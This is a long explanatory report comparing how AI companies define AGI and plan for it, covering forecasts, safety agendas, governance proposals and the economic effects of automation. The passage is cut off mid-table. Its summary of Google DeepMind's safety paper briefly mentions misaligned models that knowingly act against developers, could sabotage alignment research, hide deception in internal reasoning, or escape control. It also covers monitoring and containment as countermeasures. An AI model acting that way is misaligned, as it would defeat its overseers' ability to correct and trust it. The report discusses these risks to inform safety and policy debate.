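# How large technology companies plan for artificial general intelligence, and how their plans shape public expectations

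## What does it mean for a company to plan for artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a chess engine or a translation program, which does one thing. Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models, and their heads all expect AI of roughly this kind. Platform companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia supply the cloud services and chips it would run on.

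An AGI plan is any public document or binding commitment in which a company says what it or society should do before or after AGI arrives. These plans range from one sentence in a charter to an order for a data centre. They are hard to compare because companies define AGI differently, so the period "after AGI" starts at a different time under each definition.

### Whose AGI?

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because work has a price, so someone could in principle measure progress. In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) objected that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price, and that a system able to do a job might not be deployed for legal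 or social reasons. OpenAI's *About* page defines AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and gives no way to measure this.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis describes AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". Requiring all of these capabilities is much stricter than requiring most of them, since a system that lacks even one does not qualify. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum post, quotes earlier remarks in which he asked for consistent behaviour across all cognitive tasks and the ability to invent hypotheses.

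Hassabis's own researchers have proposed a way to measure something like this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. The researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to adults with at least an upper secondary education, then plot where each system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. They found large gaps in the existing tests for several faculties, including learning and attention, so nobody can yet measure a system across all ten.

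Morris and colleagues had earlier replaced the finish line with a ladder. They rate general systems by how well they perform on most non-physical tasks:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone, which they equate with superintelligence.

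A model is compared only with people who have the skill in question, so its English prose is judged against that of literate English speakers. Morris and colleagues place most earlier definitions of AGI at "Competent" and the one in OpenAI's charter at "Exceptional", two levels higher. Definitions of superintelligence also vary. In *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem.

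Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI" instead. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes it as smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields. It can use every tool available to a person working remotely, more skillfully than the most capable humans, and can work on its own on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body but can operate machines and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number and speed of the copies depend on hardware as much as on intelligence, so a single system with this level of intelligence would not qualify if it were slow and expensive to run.

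### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it qualified as AGI. He said "I think we're there", but invited readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Five days later, Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that the head of the leading AI chipmaker agreed. The AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test. The society collected the model's published results, which are enough to attempt a rough evaluation.

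Astra has not been shown to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, neither of which looks like outperforming people at most paid work. If physical labour counts, Astra plainly falls short. OpenAI also uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which Constantin gives as the company's definition. By that wording, Brockman's yes is at least arguable.

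Astra does not meet Hassabis's standard for AGI, mostly because its performance is uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and far lower on some practical tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, appeared within days of the AGI claims. A more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only formalised and verified it, so it does not settle whether Astra can form original hypotheses.

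On DeepMind's scale, Astra is at least "Emerging AGI", the level ChatGPT had already reached in 2023. It also has a fair case for "Competent", because it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. However, Morris and colleagues warned that a firm rating would require a standard set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the "Competent" level and judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

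AI does not yet meet Amodei's standard, because it has only some of the properties on his list and the standard requires all of them at once. It has the required ability in mathematics, but a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is hard to reconcile with skill beyond that of the most capable humans.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI because they were general, even if their answers were unreliable. More test results would not settle a disagreement about what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) illustrates this with an earlier dispute over a 2023 paper that found "sparks" of AGI in a frontier model. The parties largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as AGI.

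The same paper argues that, without a shared rule, each party can propose the threshold that suits its commercial or regulatory purposes. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that companies tend to include features of their own models in their definitions. It gives the example of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who suggested that some models had reached a kind of AGI and pointed to Claude's skill at coding. But self-interest does not explain every definition. Google DeepMind would also gain from announcing AGI, but its chief executive uses one of the strictest definitions.

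### Five kinds of plan

Mission statements have the widest audience. In its charter, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, and it makes one concrete promise. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which governs the company, can hold managers to the mission, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce it.

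A roadmap sets out stages or dates, usually for staff, recruits and investors. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a five-level scale that OpenAI showed its employees in July 2024. The levels were chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, systems that aid invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI graded itself and did not label any level "AGI". Nobody outside the company could enforce such a scale or say when the company had reached its goal.

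Companies write policy papers for governments. In the essay that contains his definition, Hassabis proposes an American standards body for frontier models, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and testing would later become a condition of selling in the US market. Only the government could impose that condition, and until it does, the proposal does not bind any developer, including Google DeepMind.

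Contracts are enforceable in court and have the narrowest audience, since they are written only for the other party. The best-known example is the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which once tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI's board had declared AGI.

Investment commitments back a company's view of the future with money, and are aimed at suppliers, lenders and shareholders. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) defends OpenAI's practice of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" by saying it comes from a belief in universal prosperity. A supplier can hold the company to a signed order, but any part of an announced total not covered by signed agreements is only an intention.

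Across the five kinds of plan, those that reach more of the public are harder to enforce, and nobody can make a company keep the ones people are most likely to see.

### How the word came, went and returned

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Researchers outside the mainstream of AI adopted it. Funding and ambition in the field had both shrunk in the 1990s, and Goertzel recalls that if you talked about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Musser recounts this early history in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

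OpenAI brought the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) into business. Its founders made AGI the company's mission in late 2015, but when its charter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) still had to explain the term to readers. By 2023 OpenAI had published an essay called "Planning for AGI and beyond", and Elon Musk had founded xAI with AGI as its aim. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, says one reason for the term's appeal was that it had helped OpenAI raise billions.

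The retreat from the term AGI came within months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many who had expected a breakthrough saw incremental improvement. Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term" that summer. Goldman collected several explanations for the change. A market strategist thought it was healthy, because investors reward execution over talk of a distant superintelligence. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, saw it as a way to avoid regulation while building the same thing. Disappointment with GPT-5 best explains the timing, but it cannot be the only cause, because Altman had already said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that AGI no longer seemed "like a moment in time".

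The term "superintelligence" partly replaced "AGI." *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) had already made the case for preferring it. The paper argues that AI's abilities arrive unevenly, so there is no clear day on which anyone achieves AGI, and that a system could threaten national security yet not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. It holds that "superintelligence" at least refers to systems vastly better than people at virtually everything. This is an advantage only while such systems are far off, because as they get closer, people will again have to decide which tasks count and which people to compare the systems with. According to Musser, the shift was less deliberate and came about because many people had begun to say "AGI" when they meant something superhuman.

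OpenAI's documents show the change in wording. The 2018 charter uses "AGI" twelve times, while Altman's principles of April 2026 use it twice and also refer to "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the principles as a shift in focus from the future to present questions of power.

Six weeks later, OpenAI was using the term AGI again. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" and wrote of a transition to "the post-AGI world", but did not explain why the term had returned. Brockman came closer to an explanation at the Astra briefing in September, when he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (reproduced in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In Siegler's view, AGI is now a marketing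 term, and OpenAI loses nothing by using it. The end of the contractual trigger explains why OpenAI was free to use the term, but not why it wanted to. The phrase "personal AGI" may be a clue, because it presents AGI as a product that a customer can have rather than a threshold for the whole world.

### Forecasts, expectations and agendas

A single plan can contain a forecast and a policy agenda, and it can also influence expectations. Each of these needs a different kind of evidence. A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a certain time, which events can prove wrong. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but might also be considerably further off. A policy agenda is what someone wants done, and the test is whether governments adopt it and whether it then works. An expectation is what investors, officials or the public believe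 will happen. Surveys and market prices can measure it, and a company can influence it but not control it.

Hassabis's essay shows why the difference between a forecast and an agenda matters. It first forecasts that AGI is "probably only a few short years away", then proposes a standards body. A reader could think the forecast wildly optimistic and still want the standards body, since Hassabis also cites existing dangers to cybersecurity. If AGI takes longer than he expects, the proposal will be less urgent but still partly justified.

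Differing definitions also make forecasts hard to compare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts and notes that expert surveys often ask about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is closer to the definition in OpenAI's charter than to Hassabis's brain-based one, so a survey's median date and Hassabis's "few short years" refer to different events.

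A harsher view is that companies never meant much of their talk of AGI to be checked. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls such talk "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilisation that attract attention and investment but are set too vaguely in the future for anyone to verify now. The description fits "a new age for humanity" well, but fits less well when a company gives a date. Altman and Pachocki, for example, wrote that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, although "may" and "significant" make even this prediction hard to check.

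## What do the companies' plans say, and where do they differ?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published an account of how they expect to reach AGI and what should happen then, but some accounts are more official than others. OpenAI's is a company plan, signed by its chief executive and chief scientist. Google DeepMind's consists of a technical paper and a collection of essays by individuals, and Anthropic's is mostly essays by its chief executive. OpenAI's plan is the most official text for anyone who wants to hold a company to what it has said, but it is also the shortest and vaguest.

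### OpenAI: automate research and spread the results

In OpenAI's plan, dated 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki set three goals: build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They describe this as the company's third phase, after it began as a research laboratory and then became a product company. OpenAI now wants to make advanced AI abundant and cheap enough for every person and organisation to use.

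An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can carry out AI research largely by itself. Altman and Pachocki believe that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". A model proposes ideas, writes the code and runs the experiments that lead to a better model, which then does the same work faster. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Altman and Pachocki justify automating AI research mainly on safety grounds. Getting AI systems to do what people intend, known as alignment, is a hard research problem, and they think human researchers will need AI help to make enough progress on it.

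But an automated researcher can also make models more capable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says that safety and capabilities research both involve implementing experiments and building datasets, so AI would probably speed up both at about the same rate. The researchers could not predict which would gain more beyond the near future. If both speed up equally, safety research keeps pace with capabilities research, but legislators and regulators, who do not speed up, have less time to respond.

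OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They do not say who would decide when to slow down, or on what evidence. The new proposal depends on governments and rivals, whereas OpenAI could act alone on its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI.

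The plan's other main argument is that spreading power makes the world safer as well as fairer. Altman and Pachocki think history shows that concentrated power makes societies fragile. They want many people and institutions to help build "resilience", meaning society's ability to anticipate, withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption. Their example is the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies added seatbelts, crash tests and driving licences.

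This works well for harms that, like car accidents, are frequent and each limited enough for people to learn from them. It works less well where a single misuse could be catastrophic. If AI makes it easier to design a pathogen than to defend against one, giving everyone the same AI still favors the attacker. Shah and colleagues would restrict models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users. OpenAI could do the same and keep ordinary uses open to all, but then it would not be distributing its most powerful capabilities widely.

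Access to AGI also doesn't give people control over it. A customer with a personal AGI can use it for work or medical questions, but OpenAI keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), sets the price and the rules, and can withdraw the service. Altman and Pachocki write that people, companies and countries should "hold power", but none of their three goals would transfer any control over the models.

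They open with an analogy to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to scattered customers. Federal loans to rural cooperatives did much to change that. The history supports their view that a general-purpose technology can transform ordinary life, but it also suggests that suppliers will not reach everyone without public policy.

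Altman and Pachocki also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". This is in tension with the charter, which defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at their work. They reconcile the two by giving people the job of deciding what is worth doing. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, which gives the plan's title as "Built to benefit everyone", noted that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the same day and that the text could read as public relations. The timing is a reason to look for commitments that require OpenAI to give something up, and the plan contains few.

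### Google DeepMind: a safety plan with stated assumptions

DeepMind's April 2025 paper, which has 30 authors and runs to more than 100 pages, sets out a research programme for preventing "severe harm", meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. Shah and colleagues plan for AI at the "Exceptional" level of DeepMind's scale. This is the same level as AGI in OpenAI's charter, so in this case the two companies are preparing for roughly the same thing.

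The paper is unusually useful because its authors state what they assume about the technology, and what follows for their plan:

- **The current paradigm continues.** Progress keeps coming from more computing power and data, and from better algorithms for learning and search. They cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024.
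- **There is no human ceiling.** AI will not stop improving when it matches the best people, so human supervisors will eventually need AI to help them check its work.
- **Timelines are uncertain.** They find it "plausible" that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore prefer safety measures that a developer could add to today's training methods at short notice.
- **Progress may accelerate.** AI that automates research could produce more and better AI, which automates more research.
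- **Progress is approximately continuous.** Gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce sudden large jumps in general ability.

Shah and colleagues also consider what happens if the first assumption is wrong. If current methods stop improving, much of their research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away. It would be worse if a new paradigm replaced current methods, because the danger would remain and they would have to rethink the plan.

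The assumption of continuity probably matters most, because it allows them to prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave superintelligence for later. However, they assume that progress is continuous relative to inputs, not time. If progress also accelerates, those increases could pass in months, before people had finished preparing for superintelligence. Their solution is bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. They acknowledge that this requires a model that is aligned, not merely contained. A contained but misaligned model might sabotage the research, and subtle sabotage of new research would be hard to detect.

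Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" sorts risks into four areas and addresses two of them, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Misalignment is when the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The paper sets aside harm that AI causes by mistake, which ordinary safety engineering should reduce. It also sets aside structural risks, where harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and no single one is at fault.

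For misuse, DeepMind would test whether a model has a dangerous capability, then protect its weights from theft, restrict access and monitor use. Testers would then try to break those protections. For misalignment, DeepMind would first try to train the model to have the intended goals. People may not be able to judge the work of a model more capable than they are, so one method is to have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If training fails, DeepMind would treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and constant monitoring.

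Shah and colleagues compare their approach with those of their competitors. They put more weight than Anthropic did in 2023 on monitoring, security and training that holds up in unfamiliar situations. In 2022, OpenAI made automating alignment research a central aim, whereas Shah and colleagues consider automation only a way to speed up the work. OpenAI's 2026 plan still lists an automated researcher first, so that difference has lasted.

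DeepMind calls its paper a research agenda and acknowledges that governance, which the paper leaves out, is "equally if not more important". The plan is for one company, but its success depends on the others too. If one developer blocks dangerous requests, a criminal can switch to a less careful developer's model. Restraint in general may also achieve little if another developer races ahead. When the paper appeared, the Trump administration and many industry leaders were intent on beating China to AGI, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025).

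### The DeepMind Institute

Google took up some of the omitted questions on 16 September 2026, when researchers from Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Its directors are Demis Hassabis; James Manyika, who oversees research and society at Google; and Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, who is also the institute's managing editor.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's directors use Hassabis's brain-based definition of AGI in their launch essay and expect the remaining gaps to close "soon". They name cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one.

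The institute's essays cover more topics than the 2025 paper and extend it at two points. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who worked on that paper, wrote about keeping AI reasoning readable. Current models often work through a problem in written steps, which lets people look for signs of deception, but newer designs can do more of the work internally. Shah and Dragan argue that losing this visibility is not inevitable, according to Сизов (2026) in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ*. Regulators or developers could limit how much sequential computation a model performs without leaving a readable trace, or require proof that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. The 2025 paper listed readable reasoning as one of several safer design options, whereas in the 2026 essay Shah and Dragan ask developers to consider giving up some designs altogether.

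The other extension concerns the form AGI might take. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that it may arrive as societies of AI agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. People would then have to govern the whole network, and aligning each agent separately would not be enough. This problem is close to the structural risk that the 2025 paper set aside.

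The remaining launch essays concern society. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven economic policies. The essays also include Hassabis's proposal for a standards body, which he first posted on X. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. Cave directs a research centre at the University of Cambridge and is not a Google employee.

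None of this is formally Google's plan. The DeepMind Institute describes its pieces as "conversation starters" that nobody should take as Google's official view. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the directors told readers contributors would disagree and would probably change their minds. They already disagree. Agüera y Arcas argued in 2023 that chatbots were AGI, while Legg said in September 2026 that it was too early to declare AGI.

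The disclaimer probably makes the essays better, since a company would hesitate to publish an official proposal to restrict its own model designs. But it also means that the essays do not commit Google to anything. The directors' seniority makes little difference, because none of them runs the development of Google's Gemini models. Forkast reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of that work on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chair and became Alphabet's chief scientist.

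### Anthropic: large benefits, large dangers and a reason to compete

Anthropic's case comes mostly from Dario Amodei, whose essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what could go right in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He covers physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He says Anthropic usually talks about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can change the risks. He adds that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI.

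In the essay, Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a task when something else is in short supply. Experiments on living cells, for example, can go only as fast as the cells do, and particle physicists are held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of ideas. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. Over time, greater intelligence may make it possible to get around some of these limits, but not the laws of physics.

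Applying this to biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of them, and that some could have been made years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If he is right, AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

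The argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks. Scientists who make several discoveries also tend to have better laboratories and more money, so we can't tell from their record how much intelligence contributed. The CRISPR delay is obvious only in hindsight, because nobody in the 1980s could tell which of many odd features of bacteria would matter. Powerful AI might shorten such delays considerably, but we can only guess by how much, and Amodei says much of the essay consists of guesses.

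*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers the dangers. Amodei asks readers to imagine his "country of geniuses" appearing around 2027 with 50 million inhabitants, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. The country might have hostile goals of its own. Terrorists or other criminals might use its inhabitants to cause mass destruction, and a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country could put much of the world out of work, and its discoveries could have unforeseen side effects.

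Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wrote the essay to jar people into a public debate, and that AI was already doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by Lockwood, that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its successor. OpenAI expects much the same thing and has made it a goal, while Amodei presents it mainly as a reason for urgency.

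They differ more over who should hold power. In the 2024 essay, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI by securing the chip supply and denying chips to adversaries. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that joined it. By 2026 he was also warning about what democracies might do with such a lead. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that they use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic opponents. He also listed AI companies, including his own, among those that could misuse such power.

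Anthropic builds AI despite considering it dangerous, and calls this position a calculated bet. It reasons that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models directly, earn the money to pay for that research, and speak with more authority to governments.

However careful Anthropic is, each strong model it releases gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Its strategy succeeds only if its influence on safety outweighs the speed it adds to AI development, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed out. Critics cited by The Decoder accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. That motive would explain why Amodei supports regulation, but it does not show that his account of the risks is wrong. Kahn (2026) considers Amodei's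 remedies more valuable than his warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

### What the platform companies want

The platform companies have generally published less about AGI, and their visions tend to fit their businesses. The clearest example is Mark Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published by Meta in July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal one to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with unnamed competitors who would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave people to live on handouts. He also expected people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what their wearer does, a product Meta sells.

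OpenAI's "personal AGI" of 2026 is close to Zuckerberg's idea, and both face the objection that a personal assistant serves its user only as far as the company running it allows. Meta had once gone further than OpenAI by releasing the weights of its leading models, which lets other people run and modify them. But in his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

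Microsoft calls its plan "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, introduced it in November 2025 and rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He instead proposed very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, with limits on their autonomy. A system that is superhuman at diagnosis need not be able to run a company or improve itself, so there are fewer ways for it to escape control. But customers often want general agents that can work unsupervised, and a company that refuses to build them may lose those customers to one that does.

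Amazon set up an AGI laboratory in San Francisco in December 2024 under David Luan, a former head of the start-up Adept. Its first task was to build agents that can take actions in software and eventually in the physical world. Amazon used "AGI" largely as the name of a product research programme and said little about governing AGI.

Elon Musk's xAI has a grander purpose, to understand the universe. Musk has argued that a curious AI that cares about truth would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. Curiosity is an odd basis for safety, since curious scientists sometimes mistreat their subjects. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, Musk justified the merger by arguing that orbit would soon be the cheapest place to run AI, so xAI's plan for reaching AGI now depends partly on SpaceX's rockets.

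Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, has been the most prominent doubter of their warnings. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and objected to the idea that only a few companies could be trusted to build it. Amodei denied ever claiming that. Huang has since argued that talk of catastrophe discourages the investment that would make AI safer. Investment has paid for much safety research but far more work on capabilities, so more money does not by itself make AI safer. Huang also has a financial interest, since Nvidia earns more when more companies build AI.

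The Chinese company Alibaba has similar ambitions. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain but only a starting point, and that the final goal was superintelligence. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from human knowledge, then acts in the world to assist people, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already committed to spending 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Wu's plan is much like OpenAI's, and it also fits Alibaba's cloud computing business.

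### Is AGI coming whoever builds it?

Most of the American plans express a certainty about AGI similar to Wu's, and Anthropic's decision to compete is based on it. Amodei has given three main reasons for this certainty. In 2024 he wrote that market forces were driving the basic development of AI. In January 2026 he added that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He also argued that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could convince them to stop. He called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

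This is largely true. Several companies in at least two countries are pursuing AGI with similar methods, so if any one of them left, the others would continue. Altman and Pachocki also say that commercial and national competition is hard to escape. Anthropic or Google DeepMind would be very unlikely to prevent AGI by stopping work on it.

The plans often use evidence that no single company can stop AGI to support the much stronger claim that nobody can. The companies point to one another as proof that AGI is coming, and if all of them act on that belief, they help make it true. They also narrow the public question from whether to build AGI to who should build it and how, which is a more comfortable question for companies that have already decided to build it.

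Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, made a version of this objection in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She pointed out that societies often hold back technologies that look valuable. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and American regulators blocked trials of vaccines against a common streptococcus for decades. The precedents are imperfect because neither technology promised as much money or military power as AGI, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has more reason to cheat too. But they do show that economic value alone does not make a technology unstoppable.

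The policies Amodei supports also count against the strongest form of the premise. The simple recipe needs enormous computation, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. He wants democracies to restrict China's access to those chips because he thinks this would slow China down. In the same essay, he suggests that democracies could use the resulting lead to build AI a little more carefully. If chip controls can slow one country, an agreement covering chips could in principle slow several, though it would be hard to get the countries to agree and to check that they complied.

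By September 2026 the companies were discussing slower development. Amodei had called for pacing the frontier, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, and Legg said the idea was "worth considering". Hassabis's framework allows for a coordinated slowdown if the danger becomes serious enough. None of these proposals would stop AGI altogether, but they all treat its timing as a choice, which is hard to reconcile with AGI being inevitable in any strong sense. It remains plausible that someone will build AGI fairly soon unless governments and companies coordinate.

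### Where the plans differ

The plans are most alike on benefits. Predictably, every company says AGI should help everyone. They are also fairly similar on how to reach AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba all expect AI to take over much of the work of improving AI, and Google DeepMind's researchers consider this plausible. Microsoft is the main exception because it prefers bounded, specialised systems.

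The companies disagree most about who should control AGI. OpenAI and Meta emphasise individual users, Amodei wants democracies to lead, and Google's authors talk more about the whole world. "Humanity has to be a part of this," Manyika told Curi, adding that he did not know how to think about safety country by country. These preferences can conflict. Restricting chips to a coalition of democracies, for example, would make it harder to bring China into a common safety agreement.

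The table compares the five companies whose statements are detailed enough to compare. Google DeepMind's row is based on statements by named researchers and executives, whose views do not bind the company.

| Company | Expected arrival | Route | Who should control it | Who should benefit | When to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No date for AGI; AI may do much of OpenAI's research by March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | People and public institutions, with international coordination | Everyone, through a personal AGI | When safety work or society needs time to catch up |
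| Google DeepMind | "Plausible" by 2030, according to Shah and colleagues | Current methods at larger scale, with AI speeding up research | A US-led standards body at first, according to Hassabis | Everyone | If the danger becomes serious enough, and together with other developers |
| Anthropic | Possibly one to two years from January 2026, or considerably later | Larger models that help build their successors | Democracies, with limits on how they use it | Everyone, with a coalition of democracies sharing the gains | Slightly, using a lead over autocracies (January 2026); then pacing the frontier (September 2026) |
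| Meta | Superintelligence "in sight" in July 2025 | Self-improving AI, delivered through personal devices | Individual users | Individuals pursuing their own goals | No trigger in Zuckerberg's letter, only care over what to release |
| Microsoft | No date in Suleyman's essay | Specialised systems with limited autonomy | People, through limits built into each system | People in general, with medicine as an early example | If a system might escape human control |

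## What economy do the plans expect, and what policies do they propose for it?

All the companies say that AGI should benefit everyone, but that goal does not specify who will earn the income AGI produces. Since April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and researchers at Google DeepMind have each published economic proposals. The proposals are based on much the same predictions about wages and profits, and differ mainly over which policies should come first and what should trigger them.

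### From wages to capital

In this account, AI takes over more and more of the tasks that employers now pay people to do. Output grows because AI does the tasks more cheaply or does more of them. A growing share of income then goes to the owners of capital, which here means data centres, chips, software and the companies behind them. If a government taxes wages more heavily than capital, it collects a smaller share of the economy's income just as more people need support.

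Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and workers receive 60% of it. AI then raises output by half, while workers' share falls to 40%. The table uses illustrative tax rates of 30% on wages and 15% on capital income.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 90 |
| Tax revenue | 24 | 31.5 |
| Tax revenue as a share of output | 24% | 21% |

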